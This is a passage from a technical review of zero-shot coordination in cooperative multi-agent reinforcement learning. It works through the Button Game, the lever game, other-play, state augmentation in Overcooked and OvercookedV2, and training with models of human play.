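One response to an unfamiliar input is to abstain. Kang and colleagues let a classifier do this, with a reward of +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, because its predictions drifted towards a constant guess. With ten classes, that guess for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. An ordinary classifier also drifted, but towards a guess among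 the labels, and it almost never abstained. The reward-predicting network earned considerably more on unfamiliar images.

The success depended on having a safe option with a known value. A cook who stops whenever the kitchen looks odd earns nothing and may block the partner, so an Overcooked agent would need a useful fallback, such as a simple routine for finishing the soup. Detection helps even less with the two cooks in the narrow passage, because that state is familiar and a detector that examines only the current state is unlikely to flag it.

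## The Button Game and the lever game: two causes of failure, separated

Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game so that its two players don't need to agree on anything. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Bob sees only the bulb and has to say which pet Alice saw. Both players gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

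Number the buttons a = 0, 1, …, N − 1, and let b be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The bulb that lights is then number

2a + b.

An even number always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog, whichever button Alice pressed. Bob could therefore be right every time with an Alice he has never met.

Self-play gives him no reason to discover this. Suppose there are ten buttons and his Alice has settled on button 3. Bob sees bulbs 6 and 7, learns what each one means, and the pair scores 10 in every round. He gets no practice with the other 18 bulbs. Now pair him with an Alice from another training run, who has settled on a button of her own. One time in ten it is the same button, and they score 10. Otherwise the bulb is new to him, and if he guesses at random he averages 0. The expected cross-play score is

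(1/10) × 10 + (9/10) × 0 = 1.

The answer is the same if each Alice uses one button for cats and another for dogs, because for either pet the new Alice still has a one-in-ten chance of lighting the bulb Bob knows. With N buttons the score is 10/N, so it approaches zero as N grows.

Individual pairs can do much better or worse than this average, because a trained Bob tends to give the same answer every time he sees the same bulb. If cats and dogs are equally common, he scores 10 with a new button when he is right about both of its bulbs, 0 when he is right about one, and −10 when he is right about neither. A Bob who answers "cat" to every unfamiliar bulb, like the networks that Kang and colleagues saw drift towards a constant guess, scores 0 with every partner who uses a new button.

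Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play and then played them against each other in every combination. The pairs did well with their own partners and failed with new ones. They also trained an extra Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and this Bob scored perfectly with all ten of the other Alices. With ten buttons, a random Alice needs only about 72 rounds on average to light every bulb at least once.

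### Tables and networks

The agents learned by independent Q-learning. Each one keeps an estimate Q(o, g) of the reward for choosing g after observing o, and usually makes the choice with the highest estimate. After a round with reward r it updates

Q(o, g) ← Q(o, g) + η (r − Q(o, g)),

where η is a small step size. The estimates can sit in a table, with one entry for each bulb and guess, or they can come from a neural network. Gessler and colleagues describe a network for their kitchen experiments but none for this game.

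In a table, an entry changes only when its own bulb lights, so nothing Bob learns about bulb 7 can carry over to bulb 9. If Bob used a table, his failure would have nothing to do with deep networks, and it would happen only if his practice had been very narrow. If all entries start at zero, Bob needs to see a bulb only once to learn the right guess, because a wrong guess lowers its own entry below zero and leaves the right guess with the highest value. An Alice who pressed a random button in 5% of rounds would light each of the unused bulbs about 25 times in 10,000 rounds, so if the learners were tables, the Alices must have explored very little.

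For a network, the outcome depends on how the bulb is encoded. If the network has a separate input for each bulb, the input for a bulb that never lights stays at zero throughout training, so the weights attached to it never change. The network's response when that bulb finally lights depends partly on those weights' random starting values. If the network instead receives the bulb's number in binary, bulbs 6 and 7 are 00110 and 00111. They differ only in the last digit, which also gives the right answer for the other 18 bulbs, so practice with one button could be enough for all ten. This no longer holds if Alice uses button 3 for cats and button 7 for dogs. Bob then sees 00110 and 01111, which differ in two digits, and he can't learn from his training which one matters.

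The Button Game therefore shows that narrow practice alone can produce a gap between self-play and cross-play. It is weak evidence about deep networks, which might do better or worse than a table in this game.

The Button Game becomes a game about conventions if it has two buttons and each always lights its own bulb, whatever the pet. Bob can then learn about the pet only from Alice's choice of button, so each pair has to settle on one of two equally good codes. Strangers score 10 if their codes match and −10 if their codes are opposite, for an average of 0. Training Bob with a random Alice no longer helps, because he sees both bulbs but can't learn anything about the pet from either. The Cat-Dog problem, from which Gessler and colleagues adapted the Button Game, is a coordination problem of this kind. Strangers succeed in it only by using a signal whose meaning needs no agreement, while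 the best self-play pairs use a different strategy.

### The lever game

The lever game of Hu and colleagues isolates the problem of conventions even more completely. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine have no labels that strangers could use to single one out.

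A pair in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1, the maximum. Players from separate runs choose the same lever about one time in nine, so they average 0.11.

Brittleness cannot explain this drop, because the players observe nothing before they choose and so never face an unfamiliar input. Poor training cannot explain it either, since every pair reaches the maximum. Hu and colleagues ran the game without a network. Each player had ten possible actions, and the researchers calculated the direction of improvement exactly instead of estimating it from sample games. Across 30 random seeds, self-play players still scored 1 with their own partners and failed to coordinate with anyone else's.

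Training with a random partner fixed Bob's problem, but it doesn't help in the lever game. When the partner pulls levers at random, each of the nine levers earns the player 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average, while the tenth earns 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The player therefore settles on one of the nine and still matches a stranger one time in nine. Training with many self-play partners fails for a similar reason. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that the best response to such a population is to pick at random among the nine levers.

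Two strangers could nevertheless score 0.9 every time by both pulling the one lever that differs from the rest. Self-play never finds this solution because 0.9 is less than 1.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method for finding it, other-play, uses the symmetries of the task. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, and there are 9! = 362,880 of them. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

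J_OP(π) = average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

so the agent trains with a partner whose policy is a randomly relabelled version of the one it would have in self-play.

Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability q. Relabelling spreads the partner's other pulls evenly over the nine remaining levers, however the partner had favoured them, so

J_OP = 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This is 0.11 at q = 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.9, at q = 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 with both their own partners and strangers.

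When q is below about 0.11, though, a small increase in q lowers the score, because the partner is still too unlikely to pull the same lever. A player that starts by pulling all ten levers equally often has q = 0.1, just below that threshold. Hu and colleagues' agents avoided this problem, but other-play only defines which policy is best, and agents still have to find it through training.

The algorithm gives each player a different random relabelling in every training episode, and can be added to any self-play method. It also raised cross-play scores in the card game Hanabi, where the card colours are interchangeable. However, someone has to list the symmetries beforehand, which Gessler and colleagues found awkward in Overcooked because the symmetries change from one kitchen to the next.

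A more basic limitation is that other-play works only if the partner uses it too. Self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever, so an other-play agent scores 0 with them, which is worse than the 0.11 it would average by picking one of the other nine levers at random. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, consider the method unrealistic for working with people. In their view, people don't always converge on such policies, even when they exist, and instead follow conventions shaped by personal context and past interactions.

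### Ties between equally good policies

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best possible choice when both designers use it. Without shared labels, a training method is equally likely to return any relabelled version of a policy. Relabelling both players in the same way does not change their score, so J_OP(π) equals the average score of two players who each received π under a separate relabelling, as two strangers would. By maximising J_OP, the designers therefore maximise their cross-play score.

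The argument assumes that both training runs find the same π, apart from the labels, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that they may not. To show this, they formalized the problem as label-free coordination, in which several designers agree on a learning algorithm. Each designer receives the same task with its labels randomly shuffled, trains a whole team on it and keeps one member. These members then play together in the original task, and the algorithm's value is their expected score.

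Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. Matching pulls earn 1 point in each round and different pulls cost 1. After the first round, each player sees what the other did. The levers are interchangeable, so the best that strangers can do in the first round is to choose at random. If they fail to match, they have to choose at random again. If they match, they have something to build on, and there are two ways to use it: both players repeat their pull, or both switch to the other lever. When both follow the same rule, the expected score is

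½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = ½.

When one repeats and the other switches, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and the score is

½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −½.

The two rules score equally under other-play, so it cannot select one over the other. Any relabelling applies to the whole episode, so both players always agree on which lever is "the same lever as before" and which is "the other lever". With ten levers the tie disappears, because there are nine other levers to switch to and only repeating guarantees another match.

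Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 teams on the two-lever game with other-play. About 51% learned one rule and 49% the other. Players from different runs averaged −0.03 when paired, although every team scored close to the best possible 0.5 with its own members. The policies were recurrent networks, but the researchers point out that a simple table could have solved the game, and the arithmetic above would apply equally to a table.

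Treutlein and colleagues then added a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several teams, uses a network to give each team a number, and keeps the team with the highest. All designers share the same network, which has fixed random weights. Its input is a record of the team's play that replaces labels with the order in which things first appeared, so shuffling the labels does not change the number. The average score between strangers rose to 0.14 when each designer chose from two teams, 0.48 with four and 0.50 with eight. They also proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaker is an optimal solution to label-free coordination.

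They still find this solution unsatisfactory because the tie-breaker is arbitrary. Of 20 random seeds for its weights, only four favoured repeating the successful pull, which they consider the reasonable rule. If two laboratories each picked their own seed, with the same odds, they would end up with the same rule with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and their agents would average 0.68 × ½ − 0.32 × ½ = 0.18. To get back to 0.5, the laboratories would have to agree on a seed in advance, but that is also a convention, and they could as easily agree on a lever.

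Sometimes no choice between the tied policies seems sensible. In a three-round variant, one player has an extra task in the last round, so the two players can be told apart. Other-play learns rules such as "after a mismatch, player 2 switches". These rules work perfectly if both players know which of them should switch, but nothing in the game makes player 2 the natural choice. The training runs split into four incompatible classes, and unfamiliar partners averaged 0.90 out of a possible 2. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer a policy in which both players choose at random after a mismatch. That policy could earn at most 1.5, so neither other-play nor any optimal solution to label-free coordination would select it.

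They propose letting designers share general ideas about how to train agents, but not seeds, parameters or code. A preference for simple strategies might count as a general idea, and it could justify repeating a successful pull. They admit that the boundary between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Measuring incompatibility

Treutlein and colleagues sorted their policies into classes by how well they scored with one another. Sriraman and colleagues formalize this approach by defining a system of conventions as a collection of sets that together contain every possible policy. An adaptable policy may belong to several sets. Knowing which sets two policies belong to should be enough to tell whether they will score well together. In practice, the researchers find the sets by grouping policies with similar rows in the cross-play matrix.

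A definition based only on scores cannot separate the two causes of failure. In the Button Game, it would put the Alices and Bobs who use button 3 in one convention and those who use button 4 in another, although Bob needs no agreement with Alice at all. It helps to ask in addition how well a single policy could do with all the partners. Take a set of partners and define

A = the average score if each partner gets the best policy for it,

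B = the highest average score that any one policy can reach with all of them,

C = the average score that self-play policies reach with them as strangers.

If self-play reaches A, the gap is A − C, which splits into (A − B) + (B − C). The difference A − B is the loss caused by the partners' incompatible habits, which robustness cannot recover unless the partners change. The difference B − C is how much more a better-prepared agent could have earned.

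| | Button Game, ten buttons | Lever game |
|---|---|---|
| A: best policy for each partner | 10 | 1 |
| B: best single policy for all partners | 10 | 0.11 |
| C: self-play policies with strangers | 1 | 0.11 |
| Loss from incompatible habits, A − B | 0 | 0.89 |
| Loss from poor preparation, B − C | 9 | 0 |

Longer games are less clear-cut, because a single policy can observe its partner and adapt. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds, the players see each other's pulls, and every partner sticks to one lever. A player that copies the partner's first pull from the second round on earns an average of 9.11 points out of 10. The partners' conventions are as incompatible as before, but they now reduce the score by less than a tenth.

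### The test for larger games

Nobody can calculate B exactly for a game as large as Overcooked, since that would mean searching through every possible policy. Training one agent with all the partners gives an estimate, but it introduces new habits and new situations together, as in Lanctot and colleagues' experiment. A cleaner test is to widen each agent's practice while keeping agents from different runs apart during training. The toy games support this test, since wider practice fixed Bob's failure but didn't help the lever players. In a larger game, a gap that remains after wider practice points to incompatible conventions only if the extra inputs covered what unfamiliar partners do.

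Other-play cannot serve as this test, because it would close the gap in both games. Relabelling Alice's buttons lights every bulb, so Bob would learn the meaning of all 20, while relabelling the levers changes which lever is worth pulling. An improvement under other-play could therefore come from wider experience or from a better choice of convention. Gessler and colleagues instead varied only each kitchen team's starting situations and kept every cook with its usual partner.

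## Overcooked: widening the starting states without changing the partner

Overcooked takes place on a small grid. At each time step a cook can move one cell or interact with the object in front of it, and two cooks cannot share a cell or swap places. A cook carries one thing at a time, such as an onion, a plate or a finished soup, and can leave it on any empty counter. In the original game both cooks see the whole kitchen, start in the same places every time and work with objects that always behave the same way. Gessler and colleagues point out that a team can reach the best score with a memorised sequence of moves when a game has no chance or random starts. Self-play can therefore produce a cook that scores highly without having learned to find the objects it needs.

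Most research uses five kitchens.

| Layout | Kitchen | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room, with everything in reach of both cooks | How to stay out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas that share the pots, with supplies at different distances | Who does which job |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow corridor around a central counter | Which way to circle |
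| Forced Coordination | Two areas divided by a counter, with supplies on one side and pots on the other | What to pass across, and when |
| Counter Circuit | A longer ring around a long central counter | Whether to carry onions round or pass them over the counter |

All five kitchens offer only onions and one fixed recipe, so uncertainty about the partner is purely spatial, as *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* notes. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the tasks do not strictly require tight coordination, which may explain why learning methods that hardly enforce it did relatively well on them.

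The agents that stalled when a human left plates on the counters included some that had trained with a population of partners or with a model of human play. This gave Gessler and colleagues reason to suspect a cause other than coordination.

### Restarting from other teams' games

To test the suspicion, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten with a wider range of starting states. Each agent was a single network that controlled both cooks during training. The procedure for the second group was:

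1. Play the ten policies together in every pairing.
2. Store every tenth state of these games in a shared buffer.
3. Train each policy by self-play, starting every episode from a random state in the buffer.
4. Empty the buffer and repeat, for ten rounds in total.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. A 400-step episode yields 40 stored states, so playing each of the 100 ordered pairings once would yield 4,000 states, 90% of them from pairs of agents that did not train together. The states in the first buffer come from untrained networks, and those in later buffers come from increasingly capable ones.

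A stored state records where the cooks stand, what they hold, and what is on the counters and in the pots, but not how a stranger would act next. When training resumes from that state, both cooks are again copies of the same network. The agent therefore practises dealing with the clutter and awkward positions that strangers leave behind, without practising with the strangers themselves.

These networks had no memory, which helps explain how a small disagreement could ruin a whole episode. If two cooks meet head-on in the ring and both try to walk forward, neither moves, so at the next step each network receives almost the same input and is likely to output the same action again. They can stay stuck until time runs out unless a random choice or a change elsewhere in the kitchen frees them.

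Gessler and colleagues then tested every pairing within each group over 500 episodes. The table gives mean scores ± standard deviations.

| Layout | Standard: own partner | Standard: unfamiliar partner | Gap | Wider starts: own partner | Wider starts: unfamiliar partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 ± 1 | 257 ± 2 | 2 | 259 | 255 ± 6 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 ± 1 | 278 ± 1 | 0 | 277 ± 1 | 276 ± 1 | 1 |
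| Coordination Ring | 214 ± 8 | 96 ± 72 | 118 | 269 ± 44 | 198 ± 50 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 ± 1 | 138 ± 70 | 61 | 200 ± 2 | 193 ± 21 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 ± 14 | 59 ± 57 | 104 | 184 ± 15 | 140 ± 38 | 44 |

(The gaps are as published, so rounding makes one differ by a point.)

In the three kitchens with a large gap, some standard agents worked as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own, while other pairings delivered almost nothing. With a wider range of starting states, no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues concluded that poor state coverage causes most of the gap, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination.

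### How much of the loss was poor coverage?

The Forced Coordination results best support the claim that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play disappeared. Self-play scores there barely changed, cross-play scores rose by 55 points, and the gap shrank by 87%. It shrank by 58% in Counter Circuit but by only 40% in Coordination Ring, so on these figures the claim is wrong for that layout.

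Standard agents in the ring scored 118 points lower with an unfamiliar partner than in self-play. Widening the starting states raised the cross-play score by 102 points, which is 86% of that loss when measured against the original self-play score. The gap between self-play and cross-play remained large partly because self-play also improved, by 55 points. Some of the agents had found a more efficient way to work and scored around 300.

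Better training therefore accounts for some of the gain. Subtracting the whole rise in self-play from the rise in cross-play leaves 47 points in the ring, 60 in Counter Circuit and 54 in Forced Coordination. These differences are the amounts by which the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank, so the improvement in skill does not account for the smaller gaps. However, better handling of unfamiliar partners cannot account for all 102 points gained in the ring.

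Uneven skill may also explain part of the remaining gap. Suppose five of the ring agents score 214 with their own partners and five score 324, for an average of 269, and every mixed team plays at the level of its weaker member. Cross-play would then average 238, which is 31 points lower, even if the agents' habits never conflicted. The actual cross-play score was 198, so about 40 points would need another explanation. Disagreement about which way to circle is an obvious candidate, but unfamiliar states that the buffer missed would also lower the score.

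A more serious problem is that the stored states the agents practised in were created by the same agents that later served as their test partners. A designer preparing an agent for a real stranger wouldn't have that stranger's states, so the scores probably overstate how well the method would work in zero-shot coordination. This matters less for diagnosing why coordination fails, because an agent that improves after seeing the states its partners create, and nothing else about them, must have been handling some of those states badly.

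But the shared buffer may also have made the agents' habits more alike. If many of the stored games show cooks circling clockwise, all ten agents start from states that favour clockwise movement, and more of them may adopt it. Gessler and colleagues argue that shared conventions could not form because no two policies ever trained together. Training separately does prevent the agents from adjusting to one another, but the shared data could still have influenced them all. Pairing agents from two groups with separate buffers would help to tell these effects apart, but Gessler and colleagues tested pairings only within a group.

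### Other ways of widening practice

Later studies varied the kitchen during training instead of the starting state. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, built a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and trained agents in them by self-play. On the five standard layouts, which were held out of training, these agents cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on those layouts, including some that had trained with many partners. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) had earlier found that agents trained on varied kitchens still failed with new partners and layouts. Jha and colleagues note that the generator in that earlier study could produce unsolvable kitchens.

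Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, compared their own method with plain self-play and with Jha and colleagues' method. Each cell below gives the agent's score with its own partner, then with an unfamiliar one.

| Layout | Plain self-play, Gessler and colleagues | Plain self-play, Kang, Lee and colleagues | Self-play in varied kitchens, Kang, Lee and colleagues |
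|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 253 / 187 | 221 / 219 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 287 / 41 | 203 / 175 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 10 | 112 / 81 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 158 / 32 | 82 / 52 |

Training in varied kitchens raised cross-play scores in all four layouts, most of all in the ring, which fits Gessler and colleagues' conclusion. The comparison is rough because the agents in varied kitchens trained for 3 billion steps and the others for 30 million. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is also a poor summary of the results. In Counter Circuit it shrank from 126 to 30, but mainly because self-play fell by 76 points; cross-play rose by only 20.

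The two columns for plain self-play differ a great deal. Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap in Cramped Room, while Kang, Lee and colleagues found a 66-point gap. Their gap in Forced Coordination was also three times as large. The size of the failure evidently depends on the training set-up as well as the kitchen.

A small game by Jha and colleagues suggests that training from more varied starting states can also change which conventions agents form. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid, which both can see in full, and earn a reward by standing on different green squares. In the test arrangement the squares are equally far away, so each training run can settle on either assignment. Plain self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained by self-play with random starting points and goals, but never in the test arrangement, scored 0.931 with unfamiliar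 partners, compared with 0.955 for a perfect responder.

Random arrangements probably encouraged agents to learn a more compatible convention. When one square is closer to one agent, "take the nearer square" works for both, so separate runs would tend to learn it. In the foraging game of Zhang and colleagues, where the agents had to meet at the same goal, varied positions did not encourage a compatible convention in this way. State augmentation may also have made some conventions more compatible in Overcooked.

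### A rival remedy: more random training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, closed the gap in Overcooked without touching the starting states. Many training algorithms include a small bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which helps the agent explore. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy,

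H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), summed over the actions a.

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. Forkel and colleagues raised α as high as 0.5, compared with 0.005 to 0.1 in the earlier Overcooked studies they knew of. After training, they had each agent always take its most probable action. As α rose, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed, and in some kitchens cross-play scores were still improving at 0.5. They also proved that, for policies stored as tables and trained with exact gradients, every run reaches the same policy if α is large enough.

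More randomness sends the cooks into more states, so better coverage could explain the result. But Forkel and colleagues also give a one-round example in which coverage plays no part. Two players each choose action 1, 2 or 3 without observing anything. They earn 2 if both choose 1 or both choose 2, lose 2 if one chooses 1 and the other 2, and earn 1 if either chooses 3. Ordinary self-play settles on 1 in some runs and 2 in others. Against a partner that chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, while action 3 earns 1 with any partner. Players that have to stay fairly random therefore learn to prefer action 3. In this game, that required α to exceed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

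Gessler and colleagues used the same entropy coefficient (α = 0.04) in both groups, so entropy cannot explain the difference between them. Entropy regularization is another way to close the same gap, though, and it can work by removing incompatible conventions.

### Habits that remain in the old kitchens

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for conventions more directly. In all five original kitchens, one cook's action helped to predict what its partner did at the same moment, beyond what could be predicted from what both could see. A cook's past behaviour helped to predict its partner's next action in only two of the kitchens. Tessera and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of rigid conventions about position. However, they measured teams that had trained together, so the result does not show how much such conventions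 would harm coordination with an unfamiliar partner.

Two cooks who expect to do the same job can fail completely. *PopGen* (2026) paired a self-play agent with scripted partners that each did only part of the work. When the partner fetched plates and served soup but never touched an onion, the agent put no onions in the pot and fetched a plate about once in 20 episodes. An agent trained by the paper's own method, which generates varied partners, put about five onions per episode in the pot with the same partner. A single policy could therefore cope, so the self-play agent failed because its training hadn't prepared it, even though the problem began with a clash of roles. Starting self-play from a wider range of states might not have helped, because the agent's copy would still have been there to fill the pot.

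Different rules may also allow more conventions. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a version of Overcooked with several vegetables and chopping, in which many joint plans earn similar scores and coordination is sensitive to conventions. So the conclusion about state coverage applies best to the five onion kitchens.

### OvercookedV2: hiding the recipe

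Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that cooks would need information from each other. Each kitchen has more than one possible recipe, and a sign shows which one to cook. In the experiments, the cooks saw only two cells in each direction, started in random places, and lost 20 points for delivering the wrong soup. The new networks also had memory, because a cook that walks away from the sign has to remember what was on it.

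There are three kinds of kitchen, each in a simpler and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the sign and the other prepares the food. The first can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, at a cost in points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button. The cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, and have to work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor feedback, but the informed cook can put the right ingredient in the pot where its partner may see it.

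Gessler and colleagues compared training by self-play, state augmentation, other-play and fictitious co-play. Other-play here randomly relabels the two recipe ingredients for each cook. Fictitious co-play trains one agent with a fixed collection of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Each cell again gives the score with the agent's own partner, then with an unfamiliar one.

| Layout | Self-play | State-augmented | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
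|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

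(The figure of about 180 is the cross-play score plus the published gap of 140.)

State augmentation tripled the cross-play score in Demo Cook Simple and left it unchanged in Grounded Coordination Ring. In the other layouts it raised the score by 18 to 38 points, but these smaller gains are uncertain because scores varied widely between pairings, with standard deviations of 60 to 115. No method brought cross-play scores close to those that self-play agents reached with their own partners.

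A team that stands still scores zero, so the teams with negative scores must have delivered wrong soups. Gessler and colleagues watched recordings in which self-play agents signalled the recipe to their partners by, for example, placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, some agents stalled and others kept delivering the wrong soup.

### Why hidden information makes conventions matter

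When both cooks see everything, each can work out from the current state which joint plans would succeed. They may pick different plans and collide, but both can choose again from the next state. When the recipe is hidden from one cook, that cook can't tell from what it sees which plans would succeed, and has to infer the recipe from what the partner does.

Suppose the recipe is onion or broccoli soup with equal probability, and the uninformed cook sees a signal s, such as an onion on the middle counter. The probability that the recipe is onion is then

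P(onion | s) = π(s | onion) / [π(s | onion) + π(s | broccoli)],

where π is the partner's policy for sending signals. If the partner puts an onion there only for onion soup, the answer is 1. If the partner uses the opposite code, it is 0. If the partner is equally likely to use either code, it is ½, and the signal is worthless. The cook may have seen an onion on that counter thousands of times, but its meaning depends on who put it there.

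In Grounded Coordination, pressing the button would avoid this problem, but it carries a penalty. A self-play team can agree on a signal that has no penalty, and starting its episodes from different states does not change its incentive to do so.

Under Demo Cook's rules, an informed cook has to put the right ingredient in the pot to earn points, so the pot's contents reveal the recipe whatever the cook's other habits. This resembles the Button Game, where the bulb identified the pet whichever button Alice pressed, and it may be why wider coverage helped so much in the simple version. Wider coverage still left a gap of 54 points in that version.

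Later work on Demo Cook Simple suggests that the format of the input matters too. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents that scored 117 with strangers, compared with the 47 that Gessler and colleagues had reported. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the gain to centring the network's input on the cook, so that a pot two steps ahead looks the same wherever the cook stands. Gessler and colleagues had placed each cook's limited view inside a grid of the whole kitchen, with zeros everywhere else. Plain self-play agents scored 104 with strangers in the later study and 36 in the original, although other differences between the studies may have contributed.

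Benintendi and colleagues describe the problem with the old format as extra conventions tied to fixed positions. The problem could equally be brittleness, since a network that has learned to use a pot in one part of its input may fail when the pot appears in another. Either way, hidden information was not the only cause of the low cross-play scores in this kitchen. The team's own method, which also shows each cook where its partner's network is focusing, raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 132, compared with 143 with the agents' own partners.

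State augmentation was also a less complete test in OvercookedV2 than in the old game. A network with memory responds to everything it has observed during an episode, but the experiment reset its memory at the start of each one. An agent that started from a stored state therefore saw the kitchen as a stranger had left it, but not the events that led to that state, so histories produced by strangers could still have been unfamiliar. It is unclear how much this matters, because Tessera and colleagues found no significant benefit from memory in any of the 11 OvercookedV2 kitchens they tested. They did find that one cook's private information helped to predict the other's actions in nine of those 11 kitchens, compared with one of the five old ones.

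## Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues built their Overcooked kitchens to test the prediction that wrongly expecting a person to play well does more harm in cooperation than in competition. They formalize their reasoning with two inequalities, and it does not involve unfamiliar inputs or conventions.

Let u(a, b) be the agent's score when it chooses a and the other player replies with b. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an optimal agent assumes the most damaging reply and picks the choice a* that secures

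v = max_a min_b u(a, b).

Any other reply leaves the agent with at least as much, so u(a*, b) ≥ v for every b. In a common-payoff game, where both players receive the same score, an agent that trusts its partner to choose well picks the a* that could lead to

V = max_a max_b u(a, b).

The inequality is now reversed, with u(a*, b) ≤ V for every b, so a partner's mistake can never help and may do a lot of harm.

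In Carroll and colleagues' cooperative example, the human's mistake cuts the score from 8 points to 1. If the human errs with probability p, the agent's choice earns 8 − 7p points on average, so the agent needs at least a rough estimate of p to judge the risk. Even an agent with an accurate model of the game could choose badly if it misjudges how often its partner errs.

### Training with a model of human play

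To test the prediction, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained a small network on each half to imitate a human cook. One network served as a training partner, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for a real person during testing. Self-play agents scored much lower with the proxy than with their own partners, and struggled to match a plain imitator of human play. Agents trained with the first network did far better.

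Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than when the agents played with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always delivered soup by the same route, even with a person standing in the way. People could learn to move, whereas the proxy could not learn during a game. The proxy also tended to get stuck, so the researchers made it act at random after three steps in one place. It played well below human level in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

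The games contained failures of both kinds. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, and they waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would circle in one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Practice with the bottom pot might fix the first problem, but the second is a clash of conventions, so the agent has to respond to the direction the person has chosen.

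A program with no neural network also failed with the proxy. It calculated a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing its partner's move. This planner did better with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did, but with the proxy it scored far lower than was possible with an accurate model of the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from the planner's assumption that its partner would move as efficiently as possible, when the proxy was much slower. The planner calculated its moves afresh in every state, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain its failure. However, the calculations were feasible in only two of the five kitchens.

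Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with the human model helped only because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner and so may have exposed the agent to more states. They thought this unlikely, partly because of their results with the planner, but accepted that practice in a wide enough set of states might recover most of the loss. Gessler and colleagues' later experiment with a wider range of starting states showed that they were right to allow for this, at least when the unfamiliar partner is another agent.

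### Testing odd situations one by one

Rare failures barely change an average score. If one game in 200 goes completely wrong, the average falls by only 0.5%. Knott and colleagues therefore borrowed the unit test from software engineering, in which a programmer specifies an awkward case and its correct result. They put trained agents in awkward kitchen situations with an obvious right response and counted how often the agents found it.

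| What is odd | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The state | The agent is holding an object that is no use at the moment | Put it on a counter |
| The state | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Play as normal |
| The partner, visible at once | The partner is blocking the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
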